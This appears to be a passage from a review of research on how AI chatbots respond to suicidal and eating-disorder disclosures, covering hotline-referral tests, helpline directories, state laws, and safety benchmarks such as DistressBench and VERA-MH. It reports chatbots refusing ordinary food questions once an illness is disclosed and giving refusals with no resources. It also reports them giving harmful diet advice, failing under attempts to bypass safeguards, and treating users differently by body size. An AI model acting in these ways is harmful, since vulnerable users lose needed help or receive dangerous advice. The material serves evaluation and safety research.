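The adequacy ratings combined several requirements, so a chatbot rated inadequate may still have made a correct referral. Some of the requirements are also debatable. Pichowicz wanted a chatbot to say directly that it could not help and that the person should call professionals immediately, but a very similar reply was a violation under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Checking whether a number works in the user's country is a much more objective test.

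The most troubling result came after the country was known. Emergency numbers rarely change and appear on many web pages, so a large general-purpose model should easily produce the one for Poland or Germany. Some of the apps may have used weaker models, or given the same text whatever the user typed.

### The same request from London

*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (Hart, The Verge, December 2025) describes a simpler test. Hart, a reporter in London, told several chatbots about struggling and having thoughts of self-harm, then asked for a suicide or crisis hotline number. The table shows the results.

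| Chatbot | First reply | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini | Accurate UK services | Numbers for other countries when Hart used a VPN to change the apparent location |
| Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek | US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a request for the user's location | Suitable services once Hart mentioned being in the UK |
| Grok | A refusal that pointed to the International Association for Suicide Prevention | A useful answer once Hart gave a location, though it sometimes refused and suggested a paid subscription |
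| Meta AI | A refusal with no resources | Services for Florida and the wider US when Hart removed the mention of self-harm; local services after a fix |
| Replika | A cheerful remark that ignored the disclosure | UK services when Hart repeated the request |
| Earkick and Therachat | A list of US-only numbers | No later result reported |
| Ash | The US 988 line | The same line in a later test, plus a pop-up with correct local services |

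One journalist sent one message from London, so this test can't show how often each chatbot fails. But it was an easy test, because the journalist wrote in English, stated the danger and asked for what the chatbots should have offered. London is also well served by helplines. Someone in a smaller country who hinted at the same feelings in another language would probably have had more trouble.

Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told Hart that unsuitable resources could leave a person "even more dejected and hopeless". Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, said that people in acute distress might not have the mental capacity to work around a wrong number and might give up. Experts told Hart that a chatbot that did not know the user's location should have asked for it before giving any numbers, instead of listing American ones and then asking.

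### From recalled numbers to directories

Some companies made changes while Hart was still reporting. Meta attributed its chatbot's refusal to a technical error and said it had fixed the error. When Hart sent the original message again, Meta AI offered local resources. The maker of Ash said it had recently improved support for users outside the United States.

About a week after the article appeared, Anthropic described the helpline banner on Claude.ai, which lists services from ThroughLine's network in more than 170 countries. Anthropic gave Samaritans in the UK and Life Link in Japan as examples. It did not mention Hart's test, and there is no evidence that the test prompted the announcement.

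Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system triggers the banner. Claude can therefore write an American number in its reply while the banner above it shows a British one. If the detector misses a message written in slang or in Amharic, no banner appears, so even an accurate directory doesn't help.

OpenAI works with ThroughLine too. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says the company chooses helplines by location and lets users contact them with one click when its systems detect possible distress. Reuters (2026) reports that Google has also hired ThroughLine, which now has a network of about 1,600 helplines in 180 countries and checks them constantly.

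In April 2026, Google's *An update on our mental health work* announced a simpler panel in Gemini that lets a person call, text or chat with a hotline. Once the panel appears, the option to seek help stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Claude's banner doesn't return for about two hours after a user sees it, although the directory remains available on its own website. A persistent panel might suit someone who isn't ready to call at first, but it could annoy a user flagged by mistake.

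These partnerships make outdated and invented phone numbers much less likely, but a person in a covered country may still be unable to use the service. It may close at night, accept only certain age groups or have no counsellor who speaks the caller's language. Anthropic says many helplines offer support in local languages, but a recent migrant may not speak them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez recommends directories that list opening hours and eligibility as well as phone numbers.

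Many smaller apps don't say which languages a hotline supports or when it is open. For *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026), three clinical psychologists scored six AI mental health apps between December 2025 and January 2026. On location and language, the apps averaged 1.4 points out of 4. None told users which languages its hotlines supported. Users saw opening hours only when Ash, one of the six, sent them to Find a Helpline, ThroughLine's public directory.

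The psychologists also tried the links. One app, Youper, produced shortened web addresses that users could not tap or copy. One of its links led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines, and another triggered a security warning. These failures occurred at the last step, when the app showed the service to the user, so a better language model would not have fixed them.

Pohrebniak works for Elomia Health, which makes a competing product, but the three raters agreed closely and the defects are easy for others to check. The framework does not test whether each listed number was correct.

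### A learned habit or a design fault?

The main problem in Hart's test was that the chatbots did not reliably use the user's location when replying. The message asked for a hotline, so they did not have to interpret a hint. Most also had suitable UK information, since they supplied it once the country was clear. Claude and Meta AI could identify Hart's location when asked, yet both offered American services without using it.

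The failure to refer people to local services is largely a design fault. Google and Meta already knew how to do it in other products. Google shows crisis hotlines in dozens of countries and languages when people search for terms related to suicide, and Hart notes that Facebook and Instagram also direct users to local services. A developer can add the same lookup to a chatbot without retraining the model. For example, Ash's pop-up gave the right services while the chatbot's own text still gave 988.

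Training probably also contributes. A model that answers every suicidal message with 988 has learned to attach that number to the topic. If it had learned that a referral should connect the person with someone they can reach, it would use their location or ask for it. The habit resembles the stock refusals described earlier. American sources may dominate the English text and approved replies on which models train, but Hart's test cannot show where the habit came from.

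Missing data are probably a smaller part of the problem in rich countries than elsewhere. Some places may have no service for a directory to list, and a local helpline may have no one available who speaks a minority language.

Product design also explains why a company's own chatbot can be safer than another app built on the same model. Developers usually reach a model through a programming interface, which may not include the company's banners, filters or location data. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put McBain's 30 questions about suicide to five models through both routes, 100 times each. The models answered directly in 77.4% of cases through the programming interface and 62.2% through the companies' own apps. Gemini, however, answered directly slightly more often in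 its app.

The difference suggests that app developers can't assume a model will have the same protections as the chatbot people know, although a direct answer is not always harmful and Cantor and colleagues did not test whether referrals suited the user's country. Earkick told Hart that its web app was deliberately minimal and gave US contacts when it had no location. A developer who chooses that default is choosing to show US contacts to a user in London if the app has no location for them.

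### What the law requires

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, defined as those that simulate an ongoing relationship or, in some states, any human conversation. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

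California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a protocol that refers a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to "crisis service providers, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line". The law does not require the service to operate in the user's country, offer help in the user's language or have a working number. It defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available "to a user in the state", so it does not clearly protect someone in Warsaw or Lagos.

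*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that the laws in Oregon and Washington also concern users within each state. Oregon requires operators to give people the 988 line's contact details and a link, with a youth line as an alternative for those under 25. Washington's law calls for "appropriate crisis resources", which is less precise but adapts better to different users, because a helpline that a person cannot understand is arguably not appropriate.

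Naming 988 makes sense for a user in Oregon, but if a company writes one script to satisfy the law and uses it worldwide, people elsewhere get the wrong number. A California bill, AB 1988, would also require operators to display 988 prominently after detecting a credible expression of crisis, according to the April 2026 version in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). After a second expression within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed it.

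Companies can do more than these laws require. In its published protocol, Anthropic names two American services and sends users in other countries to a directory of services in their region. From July 2027, operators must report to California how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. They don't have to report how many of those referrals gave the person a service they could reach, so the figures won't show which companies do this well.

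## Does protection against self-harm extend to eating disorders and their online jargon?

Protection against self-harm extends only partly to eating disorders. In a 2026 study, most leading chatbots kept refusing when researchers pressed them for harmful material about suicide or self-injury, but many gave in when the material was about eating disorders. Models also tend to be more careful once a user names the illness, which many people with eating disorders never do. It is still unclear how much the jargon adds to the problem, because the main tests did not compare it with plain wording.

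### Dangerous questions that look ordinary

A pro-eating-disorder community is an online group that presents disordered eating as a goal or identity and often uses its own jargon. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), members offer each other advice and support, often under anonymous names that keep family and friends from finding out. Some people join mainly for company, so these groups can be hard to tell apart from ordinary support groups. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took the test questions for *Safer for Whom?* from a forum they describe as both a source of support and a pro-anorexia community.

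Members of online eating disorder groups have used AI for years. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023) found people on a forum with more than 500,000 users sharing diet plans from ChatGPT and AI-generated images of extremely thin bodies.

Many requests from people with eating disorders are hard to classify because they use the same words as ordinary dieting and fitness. A meal plan that suits someone whose doctor has advised losing weight could be dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. Wang and colleagues explain that people can experience an eating disorder as part of who they are, and its behaviours as steps towards a personal goal. They may therefore ask openly for help with weight loss, without recognising the illness or the danger. A model that refused every question about food or exercise would fail most of the people who ask, and might treat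 normal concerns as symptoms.

Even a chatbot built for this audience can give unsuitable advice. In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its wellness chatbot, Tessa, after it recommended calorie counting. Many health websites give the same advice, but Tessa's users had come to an eating-disorder charity, which was a clear sign that the advice might be unsuitable for them.

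Few outsiders use the private abbreviations of an eating disorder community, so such an abbreviation in a question about weight may be the only sign that the user belongs to that community. A model that understands the term should respond more carefully.

### How Instagram's bans multiplied the spellings

In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some popular pro-eating-disorder hashtags and added content advisories to others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how the communities responded. People largely stopped using the banned tags and respelled them instead. They created an average of 40 variants for each of the 17 moderated tags, and 107 for one of them.

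The new tags attracted 15% to 30% more likes and comments than the originals. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested this was because a search now turned up dozens of similar tags, which gave people more to look at and respond to. Alternatively, casual users may have left after the bans, and the most committed members, who remained, would have interacted more anyway. Posts with the respelled tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community, so Instagram's filter was missing some of the posts that most needed attention.

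Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, found that spelling variation in the community became more common over time, an early example of the vocabulary drift described above. Language models handle a changed letter much better than a list of banned words does, so these findings apply more directly to word filters than to chatbots. A chatbot behind a crude filter could still have the same weakness.

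### Two tests by a campaign group

In 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, tested three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI) and three image generators. Its prompts were informed by research and by eating-disorder forums. It reported harmful content in 41% of 180 responses.

That figure overstates the risk from ordinary requests, because a third of the prompts had been altered to defeat the chatbots' safeguards. When the researchers asked each chatbot 20 unaltered questions, 14 of the 60 replies (23%) were harmful. Ten came from Bard, four from ChatGPT and none from My AI. The image generators, which also received unaltered prompts, produced harmful pictures in 19 of 60 cases (32%).

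Of the harmful text replies, 94% warned that the contents might be dangerous and advised the user to seek medical help. The chatbots evidently detected some danger but answered anyway, so these were action failures. Only a few of the questions to chatbots contained community jargon, and the researchers did not repeat those questions in plain words, so the results can't show whether jargon made a harmful answer more likely.

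The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend*, published in 2025, tested ChatGPT again. Researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one preoccupied with self-harm and suicide, one with weight loss, and one with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each and sent every prompt to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) to be harmful. Nearly half of the harmful responses also offered a follow-up, such as a more personalized plan.

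The 53% measures how often GPT-4o failed on a set of difficult requests, not how often teenagers receive harmful replies. The researchers wrote the prompts to reflect known interests and behaviours of vulnerable teenagers, and many asked directly for something dangerous. There were only 60 different prompts, so a few that drew harmful replies every time could raise the percentage considerably. The figure also combines all three subjects, so it can't show whether eating disorders had weaker protection than suicide.

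### What changes when a user names the illness

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, separated what users revealed about themselves from what they asked for. They built 11,712 prompts by joining a context to a request:

prompt = context + request

An ordinary context might be a wish to eat well, while a risky one disclosed an eating disorder or gave a misleading account of the situation. Ordinary requests included general questions about food. Risky requests sought severe restriction or were otherwise likely to reinforce disordered eating. The researchers gave these prompts to three small open models from 2024. The table shows the percentage each model refused outright.

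| Context and request | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context, ordinary request | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary context, risky request | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Risky context, ordinary request | 46 | 94 | 46 |
| Risky context, risky request | 70 | 83 | 97 |

Refusals depended much more on what users said about themselves than on what they asked for. Gemma refused 94% of ordinary requests when the context was risky, but only 2% of risky requests when the context wasn't. Someone who asked for a dangerous diet without mentioning an illness would usually have got one, while someone who disclosed anorexia and asked about an everyday food would often have been refused.

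A co-author of the paper, a clinician who specializes in eating disorders, rated 268 of the replies and judged only 44.7% of them safe. In the sample of risky requests with an ordinary context, every model gave advice, and 15 of each model's 21 replies were unsafe. Even when both the request and its context were ordinary, Gemma and Llama each gave seven unsafe replies, about 30% of the advice each gave. Nearly all the replies that gave advice, especially those to everyday questions, contained what the researchers call food-noise language, which can feed intrusive thoughts about food by stressing restriction, numbers or "good" and "bad" foods.

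The clinician rated every outright refusal as safe, but the specialists Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that refusing is not enough and that a reply also needs empathy. For instance, a person with anorexia who asks for permission to eat something may take a refusal to discuss it as a "no".

Protection also varied with the name of the disorder. Less widely recognized terms appeared to get less protection, as we would expect if training had tied caution to certain familiar words. These models are small and old, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. However, newer and larger models also become more careful when a user discloses an eating disorder.

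### The same question from different people

Wang and colleagues tested three newer models on real help-seeking posts from the forum: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and GLM-5.2, a far larger open model. They selected 100 posts at random and dropped three very short ones. Many of the remaining 97 contained community jargon.

Each model received every question alone and then with each of 16 invented profiles, written in the style of profiles from a pro-eating-disorder community on X. Each profile included two of three characteristics: gender (female or male), race (White, Black or Asian) and body mass index, or BMI, which relates weight to height (low or high). About 70% of the profiles also explicitly identified the person as having an eating disorder or being vulnerable to one. Each model received 1,649 messages in total. Because the question stayed the same, the researchers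 could attribute differences between replies to the profile.

Claude then graded each reply for seven kinds of harm, using a classification that other researchers had developed with clinicians. The seven kinds included general diet advice that ignores the user's vulnerability, encouragement of disordered behaviour, help with hiding symptoms, and stereotypes about who gets eating disorders. A reply scored 0 for high risk, 1 for medium and 2 for low in each category, so that:

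safety score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₇) / 14

A reply with low risk in five categories and high risk in two would score 10/14, or 71%.

Adding a profile raised the models' average safety scores by six to eight percentage points. High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models were given only the question. With profiles, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. Qwen scored lower with a profile than either of the other models did without one.

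The improvement came mostly from explicit statements about the illness, which raised scores by 10 to 14 points. Profiles overall raised scores by only six to eight points, so those without such a statement can have added little, if anything. A profile in the community's style apparently did not make the models more careful unless it also said that the person was unwell.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not consistently recognize vulnerability from language alone. That is fair, but a diagnosis also gives a model information that the question may not contain, so some extra caution is reasonable when one is disclosed. A stronger test would rewrite each jargon-filled question in plain words that conveyed the same vulnerability. If the models replied more safely to the plain versions, the jargon would be the cause.

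The models were best at avoiding helping users hide symptoms, and worst at avoiding giving unsuitable general advice or encouraging disordered behaviour. Requests for help with concealment are usually easy to recognize, but whether diet advice is dangerous depends on who receives it. The models refused outright in only 0.04% of responses, so their safety depended almost entirely on what they said in the rest.

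When users disclosed their illness, the models became more cautious about diet and exercise. But they got worse in one category, doing less to challenge stereotypes about eating disorders, such as the idea that only certain people can have one. Someone who doubts that their illness is "real" because they don't fit the stereotype could get a careful reply that doesn't address that doubt.

### Less protection for larger bodies

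The profiles also affected safety in ways that are harder to justify. Users described as having a low BMI received safer replies than users with a high BMI who asked the same question, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 points for Qwen. Women received safer replies than men, and White users received safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under five points. Replies to Black and Asian users did not differ significantly in safety.

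The pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women, although the BMI gap probably isn't all bias. Each profile with a BMI also gave a target. The low-BMI profiles described people who were already underweight and wanted to lose more weight, while a doctor could sometimes have endorsed the target in the high-BMI profiles. A clinician might reasonably worry more about the first group on that information alone. Some posts also mentioned the writer's own weight or gender, so an added profile may have contradicted the post.

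Still, the questions came from a pro-eating-disorder community, and most of the profiles disclosed a problem with eating. People can have a serious eating disorder at any body size, so a model should not be less cautious because a user is heavier. To measure the bias more precisely, researchers could give the BMI without a target, or have clinicians rate how much caution each profile warranted.

The grading also has limits. One clinician checked 90 replies, all from the condition without profiles, and agreed with Claude on 74% of the ratings. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the published scores may make the models look safer than they are. But the clinician saw only the replies, while Claude also saw the questions, which could explain some of the disagreement. The test covered only single messages, and the researchers told the models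 to keep replies under about 150 words, which left less room for a sensitive explanation.

### Sixteen conditions under pressure

Unlike those two studies, *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* (Schoene, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared eating disorders directly with suicide, as part of trying to get past chatbots' safeguards on 16 mental health conditions. The paper's abstract reports six proprietary models, while Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports eight chatbots.

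The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. Failure rates reached 100% for some other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression. Those are the highest rates, so they do not mean that every chatbot failed every time. Across the sensitive mental health questions, recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time. Claude was the safest overall, and Northeastern University reports that Grok performed as well as Anthropic's Sonnet model.

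These rates come from attempts to defeat safeguards, so they would greatly exaggerate the risk in ordinary conversations. The contrast between conditions is more informative. Schoene and Canca had earlier found serious gaps in how chatbots handled suicide and self-harm, but most models now withstood repeated attempts on those two subjects. Companies had evidently made those safeguards much harder to get past, but comparable protection did not appear for other subjects.

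Cansu Canca told Northeastern that certain models were much more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, "which are obviously much more dangerous". The comparison is inexact because the researchers had to decide what counted as harmful for each condition, which is much easier for a suicide method than for advice about food or sleep. But different definitions are unlikely to explain why a model was more guarded about insomnia than about an eating disorder.

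Common Sense Media (2025) found a similar divide in a test that was not designed around defeating safeguards. It reported that chatbots consistently missed warning signs of common mental health conditions in teenagers. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, credited companies with improving suicide prevention but described systematic failures on eating disorders, anxiety and several other conditions. The chatbots often had suitable scripted replies to clear prompts in short exchanges, but they did much worse in longer conversations.

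### Narrow learning or narrow policy?

The gap may exist because companies never designed their models to handle eating disorders the way they handle suicide. Northeastern University notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have clear policies on suicide and self-harm, but these do not explicitly extend to many of the other conditions in the study. Public pressure has also focused on suicide. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and more lawsuits followed. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death but has since added more safeguards around suicide and self-harm to ChatGPT. Annika Schoene argues that companies could build the same protection for eating disorders and asks why they haven't.

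Benchmarks can reinforce those priorities. *K-Bench* (2026) tests 33 base models from 14 companies in conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and ranks them on a public leaderboard. The leading models score above 95 on its combined measure of risk. It does not list eating disorders, so a company could top the leaderboard without working on them. The company Mpathic has built a separate benchmark for eating disorders with clinicians, but developers have to choose to use it.

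A written rule does not guarantee protection. OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023 prohibited using its models for content that promotes eating disorders, but ChatGPT gave harmful answers to four of the 20 unaltered questions that the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked that June. The policy restricted what customers could do, and OpenAI may not have trained the model to enforce it. A ban on promoting eating disorders also leaves it unclear how the model should respond when someone who mentions no illness asks for a strict diet.

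Models give less protection to users who have lesser-known eating disorders and to users who weigh more. These differences seem to come from associations that models picked up from text, where some disorders appear more often than others and the typical patient is a thin, White woman. Refusal training may then have attached caution to those associations. Company policy is a poor explanation, because a company that wrote a rule for eating disorders would be unlikely to choose to protect either group less.

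If training on suicide had taught a model to look out for people who may harm themselves, the model should also show some of that concern for a user who is starving, and a separate policy on eating disorders might not be necessary. The results suggest that too little of that concern carries over, which is what we would expect if the model had learned narrowly from its training on suicide.

Competing objectives offer another explanation. Developers train models to be useful on diet and fitness, and that training may outweigh a more general concern for the user's health. Models have not learned to answer a comparable body of ordinary requests for suicide methods. If this explanation is right, a model might have learned a broad lesson about self-harm but still give it too little weight when the conversation turns to food.

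A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on safety examples that exclude eating disorders, with examples about suicide and self-injury included for only one copy. If the copy trained on those examples also became safer on eating disorders, the training would have taught it something broader than avoiding a topic. If it improved only on suicide and self-injury, the learning would be narrow. The developer could then add a short instruction to watch for signs of an eating disorder. A large improvement would suggest that the model already had the relevant knowledge but had not learned to use it unprompted.

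## How are test prompts chosen, and what do they miss?

Test prompts mostly reflect how researchers, clinicians and language models write about suicide, and only occasionally how people at risk do. In one large test from October 2026, distress was explicit in about three-quarters of the conversations, so a chatbot could score well and still reply badly to slang or hints. Tests can also make chatbots look worse than they are in everyday use, because many researchers deliberately choose difficult prompts.

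### How the mix of prompts changes a score

A model's overall failure rate, *R*, depends on the kinds of wording it receives as well as on how well it handles each kind:

*R* = Σ *p*ₖ*f*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of messages with wording of type *k*, and *f*ₖ is the model's failure rate on that type.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of explicit messages and 30% of coded ones (both figures are invented). If 95% of the messages in a test are explicit and 5% are coded, the model fails on 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4% of them. If 40% of the messages from real users are coded, it fails on 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 30% = 13.2%. The real failure rate is almost four times the test's overall rate, although the test measured the rate for each kind of message correctly.

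The mix of explicit and coded messages can even change which model looks safer. Another model that fails on 4% of explicit messages and 10% of coded ones would do worse on the test, with a 4.3% failure rate, but would fail on only 6.4% of the real users' messages.

Tests may favour explicit danger partly because rules for it are easier to write. Peart and colleagues suggest that AI safeguards have inherited mental health services' focus on acute crisis. A developer can write a policy for an open statement of suicidal intent, test the reply and defend it later, but can't easily specify the right reply to five passing remarks. Yet even patients who have booked an appointment often hold things back. In a British study that Peart and colleagues cite, only four of 35 patients told their family doctor everything they wanted to discuss.

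### Questions written by researchers

The simplest test prompts are questions that researchers write themselves, such as McBain's 30 questions about suicide. Most are single, grammatical sentences about facts, methods or sources of help. They reflect what researchers think someone might ask, but they are easy to repeat and every model gets the same wording.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reran several such lists on three OpenAI models and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The other two are at Northwestern University and New York University.

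SimpleSafetyTests is a list of unmistakably unsafe requests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each replied safely all 2,000 times to its requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The original study reported 89% for GPT-4. The list is still a useful minimum check, but it can no longer distinguish good models from mediocre ones.

The same three models did far worse on ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Over 100 repetitions of each prompt, GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.2 29% and GPT-5.1 44%. GPT-4o graded both tests but followed different instructions for each, so stricter grading may account for part of the gap. With only ten prompts, one that always draws a harmful reply adds ten percentage points to a model's rate. Still, a developer could describe GPT-5.2 as perfectly safe or seriously flawed on self-harm, depending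 on which list of prompts it used.

### Prompts written by language models

A language model can write thousands of test prompts cheaply and spare people the distress of writing them. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, developed a method that first divides a subject such as self-harm into three levels of increasingly specific topics. A model then searches for published research on each topic and extracts details about the people the topic affects. The method also prompts a model to write questions from the point of view of suitable users, such as researchers, patients or healthcare professionals.

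The team compared these prompts with a human-written set and with generic prompts from a model given only a definition of self-harm. They sent all three sets to four unnamed chatbots, and a language model graded the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies rated harmful or risky.

| Chatbot | Human-written | Generic model-written | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.9 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
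| Model B | 8.9 | 2.0 | 15.9 |
| Model C | 1.9 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Model D | 4.8 | 2.0 | 14.6 |

The detailed topics seem to have helped expose failures, because the average failure rate was 13.8% with two levels and 16.5% with all three. Rashid and colleagues thought the human-written and NodeSyn prompts also contained more implicit requests than the generic ones, but they did not measure how much this contributed.

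These results show that the method is good at finding failures, but they don't show that its prompts resemble what users write. A model wrote the words, and many prompts were in the voice of a professional. For example, every prompt about previous episodes of self-harm had a link to healthcare professionals. The human-written set comes from a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so the two sets may represent very different people with different needs.

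The grading adds to the problem, because a reply could count as risky for discussing self-harm without offering help resources, even though that might be a reasonable way to answer a researcher. People who checked 700 results from the self-harm and medical tests found errors in 8.6% of them. The lowest failure rates in the table are below 8.6%, so grading errors could account for many of those failures.

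Three separate safety filters also let more of the NodeSyn prompts through. One classified 56% as safe, compared with 14% of the human-written prompts. Rashid and colleagues see this as a weakness in the filters, which may have missed subtle danger. But if a prompt was an ordinary question from a nurse, the filter was right to let it through.

### Simulated users with clinical profiles

For *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) at Spring Health, an American mental health company, used clinicians' knowledge but did not ask clinicians to write the messages. The team created 100 fictional users: 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 at no risk. They assigned other characteristics, such as age, isolation and past suicidal thoughts, at random. Language models suggested details of each user's life and typical phrases, and clinicians checked these suggestions.

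A language model plays each user in conversations of up to 30 turns. Unlike a fixed script, it can react to what the chatbot writes. Another model grades the conversation by answering up to 35 questions from clinicians. The questions cover whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within its role. The model's grades agreed with clinicians' grades about as well as clinicians' grades agreed with one another.

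In these conversations, a model imitates a person in distress. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time, described their mood between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told the model to match each user's style and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many simulated users then ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

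It isn't obvious who should judge whether the simulated conversations are realistic. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians may compare them with therapy sessions, although people are usually much more direct with chatbots. If so, tests in which users constantly hint could overstate the problem. The simulated users also speak English and mostly reflect American life. The researchers warn against translating the test automatically, partly because languages differ in how people refer to suicide indirectly.

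A model also wrote the messages for Transluce's simulated users. Peart and colleagues used a hand-written script, but it imitates only one young person writing informal English.

### Conversations written by clinicians

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses user messages written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors to approximate patients' language more closely. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, published the benchmark in October 2026. It contains 718 English conversations on 23 kinds of distress, including suicide planning, self-injury, psychosis and grief. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in almost all the others.

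The professionals who wrote the messages were told to include imperfect grammar, volatile emotions and everyday wording, so the messages reflect how they remember or imagine the people they treat. Professionals have heard a lot of real distress, but they may know little about the slang of people who avoid professional help and confide only in an online group.

Each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good reply, with a weight from 1 to 20 for each. A model drafted most of these lists, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Three other models decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion. They agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another. The score for a reply is:

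score = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. In a conversation with several messages, only the last reply counts.

The median score across the 25 models tested was 71.4%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored lowest, at 41.2%. When clinicians revised model replies, or in some cases wrote new ones from scratch, the resulting replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, had access to the scoring criteria.

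The table gives the percentage of weighted criteria that the models met in each area.

| Area | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the limits of an AI (disclaimers) | 8.3 | 84.6 |
| Practical steps to reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0 | 74.6 |
| Directing the user to suitable help (resources) | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| Recognizing the distress | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
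| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2 | 99.2 |

Models did best at avoiding bad behaviour and worse at taking useful action, which a test that checks only for harmful content would miss.

The very low result for disclaimers, which one line of the paper misprints as 83.3%, should be interpreted with caution. Criteria requiring disclaimers appeared throughout the test because the model that drafted the criteria was told to include one every time. The value of disclaimers is also debatable, since OpenAI's rules faulted a reply that opened with one. Dropping these criteria raised scores by at most 3.9 points and did not change the models' ranking.

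Muse Spark 1.2 probably ranked first partly because its replies were long. Its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the models overall, and longer replies had more chances to meet the criteria. Adjusting for length moved it to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan or a list of services takes up space.

Models and clinicians also seem to use different standards for a good reply. Rein and colleagues asked most of the models to compare their own failed replies with ones that met the criterion. For 85% of the lost marks, a model could identify the reply that met the criterion after reading the criterion, but did not rate that reply as better. The researchers have only weak evidence that a higher score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply, so the score is a more reliable measure of agreement with a detailed checklist than of good care.

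### What a missed resource action means

Models met every criterion for recognizing the crisis in 36,337 of the graded conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), they missed at least one action clinicians had specified for connecting the person to help. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Most of the replies offered some help, so this does not mean that chatbots abandoned a third of the people whose distress they recognized. The researchers examined a random 200 of these conversations. The model had suggested some form of human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In 8%, it had suggested no human help that was adequate for the risk.

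If the sample is typical, the model offered no route to human help in about 2% of conversations in which it fully recognized the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). More often, it gave general advice when clinicians wanted a specific service or safety step. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, it had offered a route to human help earlier but left it out of the last reply. This counts as a failure under the scoring rule, though the person could still scroll up to the earlier advice.

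Rein and colleagues report that another team used VERA-MH to test ten general-purpose models. The team found that the models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. In DistressBench, the median model met 70% of the criteria for directing people to help. Referral was weaker than recognition in both tests, but the large difference in referral scores suggests that the grading standard can matter as much as the prompts.

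### Openly stated and implied distress

DistressBench labels 553 of its conversations (77%) as explicit and 165 (23%) as implicit. This split could help show whether models are worse at recognizing distress when the user only hints at it, but Rein and colleagues do not report the models' scores separately for the two groups.

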